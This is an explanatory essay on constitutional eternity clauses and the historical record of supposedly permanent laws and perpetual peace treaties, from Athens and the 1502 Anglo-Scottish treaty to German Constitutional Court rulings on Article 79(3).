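# Constitutional eternity clauses and the record of supposedly permanent political commitments

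## What makes a law or treaty permanent on paper?

Most written constitutions include a procedure for changing their own text, but many also forbid any amendment of a named rule or principle. Lawyers call such a provision an unamendable clause, or an eternity clause, after the German *Ewigkeitsklausel*. These clauses are becoming more common. *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (Roznai, 2017) reports that more than half of the constitutions enacted between 1989 and 2013 contain one. Rulers and governments have made similar promises to one another in treaties meant to last for ever.

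The best-known example is Germany's Basic Law, adopted as West Germany's constitution in 1949 and now in force across the whole country. An amendment needs two thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, or *Länder*. Article 79(3) bars some amendments whatever the majority. In the English text from the online library Constitute, *Germany 1949 (rev. 2014)*, amendments "shall be inadmissible" if they affect the division of the country into Länder, the Länder's part in lawmaking, or "the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20". Article 1 deals with human dignity and human rights, and Article 20 with democracy, the welfare state, the rule of law and federalism.

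Article V of the US Constitution, reproduced in the University of Chicago Press' *Article 5*, sets out how to amend the document and ends with two exceptions. One barred any amendment before 1808 from affecting two clauses of Article I, including the clause that kept Congress from banning the import of slaves. Under the other, which has no end date, "no State, without its Consent," may lose its "equal Suffrage in the Senate".

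The third text is the Treaty of Perpetual Peace, which Henry VII of England and James IV of Scotland agreed in 1502. *Scotland's relations with England*, from Scottish Archives for Schools, prints a translated extract. The peace was to hold between the two kings and their heirs and successors "from this day forth in all times to come". If England made war on a prince whom the treaty covered, the Scottish king could help that prince defend himself but could not invade England. Each king also promised to ask the pope to excommunicate anyone who broke the peace.

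The German text contains an absolute ban, the American text a ban that the protected party can waive, and the treaty a promise with a punishment for breaking it. Only the treaty names anyone to act on a breach. A guardian is the body that decides whether someone has broken a commitment and acts on that decision. It is usually a court, as it has become in Germany, but for the 1502 treaty it was the papacy.

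### Degrees of entrenchment

Entrenchment is the degree to which a rule is harder to change than an ordinary law. A statute that a simple majority can repeal is not entrenched. A constitution is moderately entrenched if any amendment requires a two-thirds vote in parliament, or two parliamentary votes with an election between them. The interesting cases are those in which drafters make some provisions harder to change than others.

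The political scientist Michael Hein sorts limits on constitutional amendments into two types. A general constraint on amendments sets a harder procedure for some provisions than for others. A general prohibition of amendments rules out any change to them. North Macedonia has had a constraint since 2001. Changing the articles on local self-government takes two thirds of parliament, including a majority of the members who belong to minority communities. France prohibits any amendment to its republican form of government.

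Hein calls both types "general" because they apply at all times. Other bans run for a fixed period. Roznai writes that the French constitution of 1791 could not be amended for its first ten years, and Greece's constitution of 1975 requires a five-year wait after each revision. Some bans apply only in certain circumstances. *Limitations to constitutional amendments*, a short ConstitutionNet guide for drafters, mentions constitutions that prohibit amendment during war or emergency.

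On this typology the US Senate rule is a constraint, because a state can agree to give up its equal vote. Hein puts Germany's eternity clause in the same class, at least since reunification in 1990, because the Basic Law's last article, Article 146, allows for the possibility that a new constitution might replace it. That classification is open to doubt, since adopting a new constitution is different from amending the old one, and no majority of any size can amend what Article 79(3) protects. But it raises the right question, which is whom the ban binds.

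### Amending power and constituent power

The usual answer distinguishes the amending power from the constituent power. The amending power is the authority a constitution gives to state bodies or voters to change its text. The constituent power is the authority, usually ascribed to the people, to make a wholly new constitution. Americans were already using this distinction in the 1770s, when some states let their legislatures amend the constitution and others required a new convention. Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès, a pamphleteer of the French Revolution, developed the best-known theory. He argued that the nation exists before any constitution and that no constitution can bind it, whereas parliaments and ministers have only the powers the constitution gives them.

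The amending power falls between the power to create a constitution and the powers a constitution creates. Its holder can rewrite the constitution, but has that power only because the constitution grants it. Roznai therefore treats the power as delegated. The amending body is the people's agent and must stay within the terms of its mandate.

When two rules of equal rank conflict, lawyers normally let the later one prevail. If an amendment ranked equally with an unamendable clause, the amendment would always prevail and the clause would be worthless. On Roznai's account, the clause ranks higher and prevails over a later amendment, because the clause comes from the people as constitution-makers and the amendment only from their agent.

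It follows that an unamendable clause binds amenders but not the makers of a new constitution, who have the same authority as the people who wrote the clause. It also follows that a ban added by amendment is weak. An 1884 amendment added a ban on abolishing the republic to France's constitutional laws of 1875. If Roznai is right, a later amendment could have removed the ban.

In practice, an assembly, committee or referendum acts in the name of "the people", and the same politicians may well run it. Article 146 of the Basic Law shows the difficulty. Under it, the Basic Law lapses on the day "a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect". The jurist Volker M. Haug argues, with much of German scholarship, that Article 79 does not bind the constituent power of Article 146. Other German lawyers regard Article 146 as a leftover of the country's division that has had no use since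 1990. Even on Haug's reading, the legislature would in effect have to act as a constitution-maker. Members of parliament, who may not touch federalism when amending the Basic Law, could then help to write a new constitution without it, provided enough Germans accepted that this was constitution-making and not amendment.

Drafters can also try to rule out replacing the constitution. Mexico's constitution contains no procedure for its own replacement, and its drafters wrote that a rebellion could not end its force. The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen thought it logically possible for a legal norm to forbid its own repeal, but held that such a provision cannot keep the norm valid once it has lost its effect. An unamendable clause therefore cannot settle whether a new constitution may drop it. That depends on whose authority judges, officials and citizens accept at the time.

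### From Pennsylvania to Norway

Claims to permanence are older than amendment procedures. Frederick III issued the absolutist King's Law of Denmark and Norway in 1665 for "everlasting time". John Locke's charter of 1669 for the colony of Carolina was to remain its "sacred and unalterable" form of government. The Carolina charter had no amendment procedure, so its claim to permanence could not be an exception to one.

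William Penn's 1701 charter for Pennsylvania allowed the governor and six sevenths of the assembly, acting together, to alter any part of it except the first article, on liberty of conscience, which was to stand "without any Alteration, inviolably for ever". Modern eternity clauses have the same structure, exempting particular provisions from a constitution's ordinary amendment procedure.

Provisions meant to be permanent reappeared as soon as the colonies broke with Britain. Delaware, until then joined to Pennsylvania, adopted a constitution in September 1776 that the legislature could amend by supermajority, except for the declaration of rights, the two-chamber legislature and a few other subjects. New Jersey's constitution, adopted in July, had no amendment procedure, but it required every legislator to swear never to vote to repeal annual elections, trial by jury or the guarantees of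 religious freedom.

Maryland produced the first general constraint, out of plain regional interest. An ordinary amendment had to pass the legislature twice, with an election in between. In November 1776 Solomon Wright, a delegate from the Eastern Shore, proposed also requiring the votes of two thirds of all members of both chambers for any change to the provisions on the Eastern Shore. The Eastern Shore had six of the fifteen senators, so the nine western senators could never reach the required ten votes alone.

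The idea reached Europe in print when Benjamin Franklin had the American state constitutions translated and published in Paris in 1783. Europe's first unamendable clause came in 1798, in a constitution that France imposed on Switzerland and that no other country copied. In 1814, Norway's constitutional assembly added one as its last act. Under this clause, amendments must never contradict the constitution's principles and may only modify particular provisions without altering its "spirit". Historians are not sure how the clause came about, but the proposal probably goes back to the regent, the Danish prince Christian Frederik. The leading lawyers in the assembly had studied in Copenhagen, where they could learn about both the American constitutions and the Danish tradition of unalterable law.

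Norway's unamendable clause, which protects the constitution's principles and spirit, is the oldest still in force anywhere. Its longevity is somewhat surprising given the warning in ConstitutionNet's guide that such clauses leave it unclear what anyone may amend, and so may cause more uncertainty than stability. But the vagueness also makes it hard to show that anyone has clearly broken the clause.

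### Why drafters want the word "never"

The standard justification for permanence is precommitment, usually illustrated with an example from the political theorist Jon Elster. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens but knows that their song will make him steer for the rocks, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast beforehand. Similarly, a people that knows it may panic or fall for a demagogue can limit its own future choices while it is calm.

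The comparison with Ulysses is a good one, but it makes constitutions look better than they are in two respects. Ulysses bound himself, whereas the drafters of 1814 bound Norwegians not yet born, and their right to do so is itself disputed. Ulysses also stayed tied because his crew, whose ears he had stopped with wax, ignored his later orders. A precommitment needs a guardian who will keep refusing after the person bound has changed his mind, and most of the early clauses named none.

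Richard Albert, a scholar of comparative constitutional law, classifies unamendable clauses by what their drafters hope to achieve. Preservative clauses protect a structure that the drafters value, such as federalism, a republic or secular government. Transformational clauses commit the state to change, typically by protecting rights that the old regime denied. For example, Portugal's 1976 constitution, written after a revolution, included collective ownership of the main means of production among its many unamendable principles. Reconciliatory clauses secure peace between former enemies, for example by making an amnesty unamendable.

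Albert's scheme does not easily fit provisions won through hard bargaining. Maryland's Eastern Shore wanted a veto and had the votes to get one; it was not trying to reconcile with anyone. The slave-trade exception in Article V is also hard to classify, since it protected an existing trade but only for twenty years. Constitute's *Unamendable provisions* gives a cruder explanation that fits these cases better. It says some provisions are unamendable because they are fundamental, and others because they are "so politically contentious" that the drafters would rather not reopen the debate.

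Finally, a clause can be worth writing even if it will not hold, because it shows citizens and foreigners what the state stands for and makes a breach visible. This was a large part of the German motive. The Nazis had used the Enabling Act of 1933 to dismantle the Weimar Republic with an appearance of legality. Thomas Dehler, later West Germany's first minister of justice, did not expect Article 79(3) to stop another dictatorship. He wanted to deny the next one its "mask of legality", so that no revolutionary could claim to have set the constitution aside by lawful means.

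### No end date, no way out

A rule may be called permanent because it has no end date or because there is no way to end it, and neither implies the other. Almost every ordinary statute lacks an end date, but parliament can repeal it at any time. The Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment* points out that, of the exceptions in Article V, the ban that protected the slave trade was absolute but temporary, while the Senate rule is permanent but less than absolute.

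A perpetual treaty states in its text that it, or the state of affairs it creates, is to last forever. A treaty of indefinite duration has no end date, but it may well allow a government to withdraw on notice. Some constitutional drafters have deliberately included a procedure for ending an arrangement. In 2003 Liechtenstein's ruling prince, Hans-Adam II, and his son initiated an amendment that lets voters and parliament abolish the monarchy. Abolition is the only constitutional change that does not need the prince's consent.

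A law or treaty is permanent on paper if its text offers no way out. Lock-in is a much stronger condition, in which a value, rule or institution will persist for a very long time and nobody can change it any longer. A commitment that its makers declared permanent may still not be locked in, because people may have escape routes, meaning ways to get free of it, lawful or not.

### Five outcomes

| Outcome | What has happened | Example |
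|---|---|---|
| Kept | The commitment is in force and people observe it, or it has run its full stated term | Norway's clause of 1814 |
| Revised by lawful procedure | Those entitled to change or end it do so by a route that the law openly provides | A government leaves a treaty by giving the required notice |
| Evaded | People get round the commitment while the constitution or treaty formally stays in force | Portugal, 1989 |
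| Replaced | A new constitution takes over, and the old one's unamendable clauses lapse | Albania, 1928 |
| Broken by force | War, a coup or a revolution ends it | England and Scotland, 1513 |

England and Scotland signed a treaty of perpetual peace in 1502, but by 1513 they were at war and James IV of Scotland had died in battle at Flodden. Cannon remarks in *‘perpetual peace’, treaty of* that the treaty "lasted no longer than most perpetual treaties". Albania's republican constitution had an unamendable clause barring monarchy. In 1928 the president, Ahmet Zogu, declared himself king and brought in a new constitution with an unamendable clause protecting the monarchy.

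"Kept" covers both clauses that have survived a serious attack and clauses that nobody has ever wanted to break. A clause's age helps a little in telling them apart. The relevant measure is the hazard rate, the chance that a commitment still in force ends within the next year.

The line between lawful revision and evasion is the hardest to draw. Most unamendable clauses do not explicitly protect themselves from amendment. This permits a double amendment, in which legislators first amend the clause that forbids a change and then make the change. Portugal's politicians dropped collective ownership in 1989 by rewriting the list of unamendable principles, and nobody asked the court to rule on it. Some lawyers accept double amendments as valid because each step follows the prescribed procedure. Roznai thinks they may amount to a "fraud upon the constitution" and would read every unamendable clause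 as implicitly protecting itself. Double amendments count as evasion in the table, whether or not a court would have found them legal, because they defeat the clause's only purpose.

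## How long did the perpetual laws and peace treaties of earlier centuries last?

The double amendment is much older than modern constitutions. In 431 BC, the first year of its war with Sparta, Athens put 1,000 talents of silver into a special reserve. Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 translation) records that anyone who proposed spending the money, or put such a proposal to the vote, faced death, unless the purpose was to defend the city against an enemy fleet. A note to the 1919 translation adds that the reserve came out of 6,000 talents stored on the Acropolis, so it was a sixth of that money.

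The Athenians left the money untouched for nineteen years, until Chios, their greatest remaining ally, revolted in 412 BC. They had lost a large fleet in Sicily the year before and expected other allies to revolt too. No enemy ships were attacking the city, so the exception did not apply. According to Thucydides, the alarmed Athenians at once lifted the penalty and voted to spend the money on warships.

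Read literally, the rule punished proposals to spend the silver but not proposals to lift the penalty. Portugal's politicians used the same kind of loophole in 1989. The threat of death worked by deterring the first person to speak, but it could not hold once most of the assembly wanted the money, because the assembly had made the threat and could withdraw it. Still, the rule had kept the silver available until Athens needed it.

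Other Greek cities also protected their laws with penalties, including outlawry, confiscation and exile. Athens did so even though its citizens were proud of how readily they changed their laws. Schwartzberg (2004), in *Athenian Democracy and Legal Change*, argues that entrenchment made the city's commitments more credible to allies, who found it difficult to deal with a city that could reverse its decisions at any assembly. This explains promises to other cities better than it explains the silver reserve, which the Athenians seem to have protected mainly because they distrusted themselves.

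### Laws declared perpetual

Henry IV of France issued the Edict of Nantes in April 1598 to end more than thirty years of religious civil war, and declared it perpetual and irrevocable. The edict let Protestants worship in certain places, hold public office and take lawsuits to courts that included Protestant judges. Separate royal grants let them garrison fortified towns. Louis XIII took the towns away in 1629, after defeating a series of Protestant revolts, and by 1679 Louis XIV had abolished the special courts, which left nobody inside France able to hold the king to the edict.

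Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes in October 1685, 87 years after his grandfather issued it. His stated reason was that most Protestants had become Catholics and no longer needed it. Many had converted because he had billeted soldiers in their homes. He declared the revocation perpetual and irrevocable, as the edict had been. It lasted until 1787, when Louis XVI gave Protestants back their civil status, though not the right to worship in public.

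Holland's Perpetual Edict lasted a much shorter time, a little under five years. In August 1667 the States of Holland, the assembly of the richest Dutch province, abolished the office of stadtholder there. The stadtholder had been something between a governor and a prince, and the office had usually gone to the House of Orange. Johan de Witt, the province's leading minister, wanted to keep it from the sixteen-year-old William of Orange. According to a Dutch story, an official present stuck his penknife into the document and said he was testing what steel could do against parchment. In 1672 France invaded, and crowds in the towns demanded William's appointment. The States repealed the edict and made him stadtholder in early July, and a mob killed de Witt in August.

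The Danish King's Law of 1665 lasted longest, perhaps because it protected the king, who was best placed to defend it. It let him make and repeal every law except this one, so he could not lawfully give up absolute rule. In Norway it ended after 149 years, in 1814, when Denmark lost the country in the Napoleonic Wars and the Norwegians wrote their own constitution. In Denmark it survived until the revolutions of 1848. In March of that year a crowd marched on the palace in Copenhagen, and Frederick VII, who had been king for two months, agreed to give up absolute rule. He signed a constitution in June 1849, 184 years after the King's Law. The revolutions of 1848 also ended the tax exemption of Hungary's nobles, whose privileges had been made unamendable by an act of 1741.

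Carolina's "unalterable" form of government never came into general use, so it makes little sense to say how long it lasted. John Locke was secretary to the eight English proprietors who owned the colony, and historians still argue about how much of the document he wrote. It provided for a society of hereditary nobles and bound tenants in what was then mostly forest. The settlers' assembly never accepted it. The proprietors issued a revised version in 1670, less than a year after the first, and revised it again in 1682 and 1698 before eventually giving up.

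The last case is the Acts of Union of 1800, which joined Ireland to Great Britain from the following January. Their fifth article merged the established Protestant churches of the two countries. The united church's doctrine and government were to "remain in full force for ever", and its preservation was "an essential and fundamental part of the Union". But only about one in eight Irish people belonged to it, and the Catholic majority resented having to support it. After a failed Irish rising in 1867, William Gladstone won the 1868 general election on a promise to disestablish the church in Ireland, and Parliament passed his Irish Church Act in 1869. An English canon, William Selwyn, tried to challenge the act in 1872, but the judges replied that no court in the country could question an act of Parliament.

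The pressures differed. Athens and Holland were facing military disaster, the Danish king and the British Parliament gave way to people whom the old arrangement shut out, and Louis XIV acted when the people his predecessor had protected could no longer resist. But in every case the institution that had made the law, or its direct successor, also ended it. This is what one would expect from the rule that a later law prevails over an earlier one of equal rank. A king could replace an earlier king's "perpetual" edict with a new one, and none of these laws had a guardian with the power to block its repeal.

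### Perpetual peaces

A perpetual peace is even weaker in one respect, since either side can end it alone. The table gives five well-known examples. Each length is the difference between the two years.

| Parties | Start | End | Years | What ended the peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantium and Persia | 532 | 540 | 8 | Persia attacked Roman Syria |
| England and Scotland | 1502 | 1513 | 11 | Scotland invaded England |
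| France and the Swiss | 1516 | 1798 | 282 | France invaded Switzerland |
| Russia and Poland | 1686 | 1772 | 86 | Russia joined in the first partition of Poland |
| Britain and France (Rijswijk) | 1697 | 1702 | 5 | Britain declared war over the Spanish succession |

The emperor Justinian made the peace of 532 with Khosrau I of Persia. Despite its title, *Six years of Perpetual Peace* (Lisson 2017), a museum magazine's survey of peace agreements, gives dates that show the peace lasted eight years. Lisson writes that Justinian trusted the peace so much that he neglected the defence of his eastern provinces, and Khosrau took advantage. If so, the promise of permanence helped to end the peace. An earlier ceasefire between the two empires was meant to last seven years but held for twenty.

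France and the Swiss made peace in 1516, the year after Francis I defeated a Swiss army at Marignano. The peace let French kings hire Swiss soldiers and brought the cantons French money, and a further treaty in 1521 regularized the hiring. The peace ended when France invaded Switzerland in 1798. The invasion also led to the Swiss constitution of that year, the first modern national constitution in Europe with an unamendable clause.

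It is debatable when the peace between Russia and Poland ended. Russia bought Kiev and the surrounding area for 146,000 rubles in the agreement, which, according to The Moscow Times' *Today in History, May 16* (2013), fixed Russia's borders until the late eighteenth century. The table therefore dates the end of the peace to 1772, when Russia, Prussia and Austria each seized part of Poland. One could also choose 1733, when Russian troops fought in Poland over who should be its king, or 1792, if only a full-scale war between the two states counts. The peace would then have lasted 47 or 106 years.

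The five peaces lasted 5, 8, 11, 86 and 282 years. The median is 11 years and the mean is 78. Only the Russian and Polish peace lasted close to 78 years, and the Swiss peace alone accounts for 72 per cent of the total. Without the Swiss peace, the mean falls to about 28. Moving the end of the Russian and Polish peace to 1733 or 1792 changes the mean to 71 or 82 but doesn't change the median.

If all five peaces had faced the same constant risk of breaking down, their median duration would probably be about 69 per cent of the mean, or 54 years. It was actually 14 per cent of the mean. Five cases cannot establish much, but this gap suggests that the peaces faced very different risks, with three likely to break within a decade or so and one resting on a bargain that both sides wanted to keep. An average lifespan for perpetual treaties would therefore describe neither kind.

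### What "perpetual" promised

Rulers could see that perpetual peace treaties usually failed. Britain and France promised each other a "universal and perpetual peace" at Rijswijk in September 1697, were at war by May 1702, and used the same words again when they made peace at Utrecht in 1713. The legal historian Randall Lesaffer argues on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, that "perpetual" had a specific legal function, although repeating the promise looks naive or cynical.

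European lawyers of the late Middle Ages distinguished a peace, which ended a war for good, from a truce, which only suspended it. The word "perpetual" marked a peace. A truce could last for decades and restore trade, property and ordinary relations, so that from day to day it looked just like peace. The Dutch Republic and Spain had a truce from 1609 to 1621. When a truce ran out, either side could resume fighting without breaking its word, although lawyers disagreed about whether it first had to declare war again.

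The truce that Russia and Poland signed in 1618 left open the kind of claim that a true peace was supposed to settle. Poland kept Smolensk, and its prince Władysław kept his claim to the Russian throne, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard.

According to Lesaffer, a peace that ended a war for all time also settled the quarrel that had caused it, either by a binding compromise or by a promise not to use force over whatever remained unsettled. Each side therefore lost its right to fight over that quarrel but kept its right to fight over other matters. The Italian jurist Baldus de Ubaldis concluded in the fourteenth century that a new war did not violate a peace treaty if it was about something the treaty did not cover. In the seventeenth century, Samuel Pufendorf stated the underlying principle that the treaty ended the right to fight over the old cause.

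A ruler who wanted war with a treaty partner could thus respectably argue either that the other side had already broken the treaty or that he had a new cause for war. The allies used both arguments in May 1702. When the Dutch declared war on France, they listed the ways Louis XIV had broken the terms of Rijswijk. The British concentrated on events since 1697, above all Louis's acceptance of the Spanish throne for his grandson. By the British argument, Britain had kept its promise even though the peace had lasted less than five years.

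The table therefore measures how long peace held, which is not quite the same as how long anyone kept a promise. In at least one case, the war did break a promise. The treaty of 1502 barred the Scottish king from invading England even if England attacked his ally. When Henry VIII attacked France, Scotland's ally, in 1513, James IV invaded England anyway. He could not plead a new cause, though he did complain of earlier English breaches. The threat of excommunication, the treaty's penalty, did not stop him from invading, and he died excommunicated.

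On Lesaffer's account, the drafters seem more sensible and their promise more limited. A commitment never to reopen old quarrels is worth having, particularly for whoever gained territory in the last war, but a ruler can keep it and still fight every few years because new grievances are easy to find. According to an interview in Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022), Peter the Great swore to respect Russia's treaties with Sweden, sent ambassadors to Stockholm to confirm the oath, and attacked the Swedish town of Narva just as they arrived. Russia gave its reasons later, beginning with a resentment. Governments took the trouble to argue their case, which is the best evidence that the law mattered, but there is much less evidence that it decided whether they fought.

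### Eight thousand treaties

Writers on war often repeat that some 8,000 peace treaties, all meant to last forever, stayed in force for an average of two years. If this were true, it would answer this section's question, and five examples would add little.

The claim does not trace back to any historian. The nearest dated version is in Peloquin (2007), *Peace Is Rare*, an item on a website where preachers share sermon material. It reports 286 warless years out of 3,530 and 8,000 broken treaties, but it does not say the treaties were perpetual or give a two-year average. It cites *Personnel Journal*, a magazine for personnel managers, without an issue or date, so the claim can't be traced further. It also gives the share of warless years as "less than 8 percent", although 286 out of 3,530 is 8.1 per cent.

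A similar statistic, that the world has had only 292 years of peace since 3600 BC, is no more reliable. *Myths About War and Violence* (Gleditsch, 2016) traces it to a newspaper article by the American journalist Norman Cousins, who presented it as an "imaginary experiment" and attributed the calculation to a Norwegian called Dr. Storhjerne, or "Dr. Brainy". Cousins seems to have taken the number of peaceful years from vague suppositions by European historians of the later nineteenth century, and he invented the accompanying figures on arms races. Later writers repeated the numbers without mentioning that the experiment was imaginary. The story was exposed as early as 1962, and RAND's *The great statistics of wars "hoax"* follows its spread through the press, but Gleditsch still found it in an academic textbook from 2013.

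Other versions are equally hard to trace to an author. The *Guinness Book of World Records* credited a count of peaceful years to a Swiss scholar named Jean-Jacques Babel. A search of library catalogues found one person of that name, a physiologist.

The figure of 8,000 treaties may go back to the same nineteenth-century guesswork, although Gleditsch does not discuss it. No known data support it, and the claim is best treated as folklore. Calculating the average would require start and end dates for each of 8,000 treaties, going back to the Bronze Age, and a consistent rule for deciding when a peace had ended. Such a rule is hard to apply even to Russia and Poland.

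### The treaties that nobody remembers

A related weakness is that the five peaces in the table are there because they are well known. People retell the story of a perpetual peace that collapsed, partly because of the irony. When such a peace holds, it turns into ordinary relations between neighbours, and after a century or so people may forget there was ever a treaty.

Adding just two treaties to the list raises the median from 11 years to 31. The first is the oldest known peace treaty, which Ramesses II of Egypt and the Hittite king Hattusili III made in about 1259 BC, after their empires had fought to a standstill in Syria. Versions from both sides survive, according to the textbook publisher Macmillan's *The “Eternal Treaty” between the Egyptians and Hittites (c. 1259 B.C.E.)*. The peace held for about eighty years, until the Hittite empire collapsed. The second is the treaty of Utrecht,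 which reused the wording of Rijswijk between the same two powers and was followed by 31 years without a declared war between them.

These two cases change the result a lot, and there is as much reason to include them as the original five. Choosing Rijswijk instead of Utrecht as the example of an Anglo-French peace is enough to make perpetual treaties look much more fragile.

The same goes for comparing treaties with laws, because neither list is a random sample. Leaving out Carolina and counting the Danish law's life in Denmark, the perpetual laws described above lasted 5, 19, 69, 87, 102 (Louis XIV's revocation), 107 (the Hungarian act) and 184 years, with a median of 87. Perpetual laws might plausibly outlast perpetual peaces, since a foreign enemy cannot repeal a law by itself, but these lists can't establish that they do.

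The bias probably makes perpetual commitments look less durable than they were, but this is uncertain. Minor rulers must also have sworn many perpetual peaces that fell apart within months and that no chronicler thought worth recording, and including those would bring the median duration back down.

A better estimate would start from the treaties instead of the stories. The *Consolidated Treaty Series*, which Lesaffer cites for the texts of Rijswijk and Utrecht, covers 1648 to 1919. A researcher could take every peace treaty in it that contains the word "perpetual" or an equivalent, decide in advance what counts as an ending, and trace each treaty forward, including those that were never broken. Until someone does this, researchers can use the old treaties to study how perpetual commitments fail, but they cannot reliably estimate the failure rate.

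## Has Germany's eternity clause ever stopped an amendment?

Unlike the perpetual laws of earlier centuries, Germany's eternity clause has a court to enforce it. The Federal Constitutional Court can declare an amendment to the Basic Law void if it breaches Article 79(3). Challengers have asked it to do so several times, but from its founding in 1951 through January 2024, when it ruled on an amendment about party funding, it never did.

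Strictly speaking, then, the clause has never stopped an amendment. But the Court has twice upheld an amendment while reading it so narrowly that the authorities could do less with it than its wording suggested. Whether the clause has worked depends largely on how much weight one gives those narrow readings.

### What Article 79(3) covers

The clause protects only the basic structure of federalism. It does not guarantee the survival of any individual Land, and three merged to form Baden-Württemberg in 1952. Amendments can also change the Bundesrat's present powers, as long as the Länder keep a real say in federal lawmaking.

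The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 30 June 2009*, on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, explains that Article 20 protects the republic, democracy, the rule of law, the welfare state and federalism.

Article 79(3) protects the principles in Articles 1 and 20, but it does not list the articles between them. Articles 2 to 19 contain most of the individual rights, such as free speech, property and the inviolability of the home. An amendment may restrict or delete one of these rights unless that would damage a principle in Article 1 or Article 20. Under the 2009 judgment, an amendment cannot touch the substance of those elementary rights that respect for human dignity requires. Article 19 also forbids encroachment on the "essence" of any basic right, but that rule applies to ordinary laws, not amendments. According to the summary at the head of the German text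 of *Großer Lauschangriff* (2004), the judges declined to equate a right's essence with human dignity.

The list is exhaustive, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024). It includes neither Article 79(3) itself nor the Court that enforces it. But the judges have not always read the list so strictly. In 2009 they held, based on the protection of democracy, that the Basic Law guarantees Germany's sovereign statehood, which the clause does not mention.

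### The precedent of 1933

In March 1933 the Reichstag, the parliament of the Weimar Republic, passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own, including laws that departed from the constitution. The act needed the same two-thirds majority as a constitutional amendment, and it got that majority with the Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding and stormtroopers in the hall. The Weimar constitution had no unamendable clause, and its leading commentator, Gerhard Anschütz, held that a large enough majority could change anything in it. The Nazis never formally repealed the constitution.

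In 1946 and 1947, ten of the sixteen new Länder put unamendable clauses in their constitutions, so the drafters of the Basic Law had German models to draw on. Three of the ten were in the Soviet zone, where Liberals and Christian Democrats still had enough influence to get such clauses adopted. By then the drafters were worried about Stalin as well as Hitler.

Thomas Dehler's modest hope that the clause would deny a future dictatorship its "mask of legality" makes sense against this background. Hitler had stormtroopers in the chamber but still sought a vote, presumably because judges and civil servants would obey a lawful government more readily than a putsch. Article 79(3) would not stop such a government directly, but it could serve Dehler's purpose by making those officials hesitate. If it did, there may be no functioning court left to record its effect.

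### Five challenges

In 1968, as part of a package of emergency laws, parliament amended Article 10, which protects the privacy of letters and telephone calls. When the state taps someone's phone to protect the democratic order or national security, the new wording allows a statute to provide that the person is not told and that agencies appointed by parliament, instead of the courts, review the tapping. *Klass and Others v. Germany*, a later European Court of Human Rights judgment on the same surveillance law, quotes the text. The amendment poses a clear difficulty under Article 79(3) because someone who never learns of a tap cannot challenge it.

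The Constitutional Court upheld the amendment by five votes to three on 15 December 1970. The majority held that the clause exists to stop anyone from using legal procedures to abolish the substance of the constitutional order, and that an amendment may depart from a protected principle in a special situation if there are good reasons. The majority also read into the amendment an unwritten duty to inform the person under surveillance afterwards, once the authorities can do so without defeating the surveillance's purpose. *Klass and Others v. Germany* recounts that the judges struck down the part of the surveillance statute that ruled out such notice.

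Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970), in their *Dissenting Opinion on the Judgment of 15 December 1970*, held that the amendment was void. They argued that its wording was clear and that anyone who found a duty to give notice in it had misunderstood it. In their view, judges may uphold an ordinary statute by interpreting it in line with the constitution, but this case concerned whether part of the constitution was itself valid, so judges had to measure what parliament had actually written against Article 79(3). According to the German weekly Jungle World, the three were the first to use judges' new right to publish dissents. One of them, Fabian von Schlabrendorff, was among the few survivors of the July 1944 plot against Hitler.

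The asylum case of 1996 showed even more clearly how little of the catalogue of rights the clause protects. The Basic Law had guaranteed asylum, without qualification, to anyone persecuted on political grounds. In 1993 parliament kept the right but excluded people who arrived through a safe third country. All of Germany's neighbours counted as safe, so nobody who came by land could rely on the right any more. The Court upheld the amendment. It held that the right to asylum is not part of the guarantee of human dignity, and that parliament could have abolished the right completely. In the same decade the Court also upheld an amendment that prevented former owners from undoing the expropriations of 1945 to 1949 in the Soviet zone.

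The clause came closest to defeating an amendment in 2004. Six years earlier, parliament had changed Article 13 to let the police bug private homes, a power critics called the "major eavesdropping". The new text allowed this only if the police suspected a particularly serious crime specifically listed in a statute and other methods would be futile or disproportionately difficult. Three judges normally had to issue a warrant with a time limit. DW's *German Eavesdropping Law Unconstitutional* (2004) reports that three politicians of the liberal FDP were among those who challenged the amendment, although their party had been in the government that passed it.

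In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004*, the majority held that human dignity includes a core of private life that the state may never enter, however serious the crime. The amended Article 13 does not mention this core, but the majority reasoned that parliament need not repeat, in each amendment, constitutional rules that apply anyway. Read together with Article 1, the amendment permitted only bugging laws that kept the police out of the core, so it did not breach Article 79(3).

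The existing bugging law failed this standard in several respects, and parliament had until 30 June 2005 to correct it. The police may not listen while a suspect is alone or with close family, unless they have specific signs that the talk will be about crimes. If they record something intimate by accident, they must stop, delete the recording and not use it.

Two of the eight judges, Renate Jaeger and Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt, thought the amendment itself was void. They pointed out that nobody can tell whether a private conversation is intimate without first listening to it, so the intrusion comes before the test that is supposed to prevent it. They also revived the argument of 1970 that if judges may use the protected principles to rewrite an amendment, the amendment can hardly ever violate them. In their view, Article 79(3) exists to keep the principles intact in the text of the constitution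 and to stop people from gradually weakening them.

This is a strong objection to the majority's method. Taken to its conclusion, the method means that an amendment fails only if its drafters expressly exclude the safeguards that judges would otherwise supply, and careful drafters will not do that. The dissenters agreed with the majority that parliament had to change the bugging law, but disagreed with it about whether the constitution should keep a sentence that permits more than the state may do.

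The Lisbon case of 2009 mainly concerned the EU's Lisbon Treaty. The complainants argued that the treaty moved so much power to the European Union that Bundestag elections would become pointless. They also challenged a small accompanying amendment, which among other things required the Bundestag to bring certain cases before the EU's court if a quarter of its members demanded it. The Federal Constitutional Court saw no way the amendment could affect any protected principle. It also found the treaty acceptable, but barred the government from completing ratification until parliament had passed a law giving itself a larger say in EU decisions. All eight judges agreed on the result, though one disagreed with the reasoning.

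The judgment matters more for the limits it set on later governments. The drafters had aimed the clause at domestic tyrants, but the court used it to limit European integration. It held that no parliamentary majority may take Germany into a European federal state, because only the people can decide that. It also claimed the power to declare EU acts inapplicable in Germany if they violate the principles of Articles 1 and 20.

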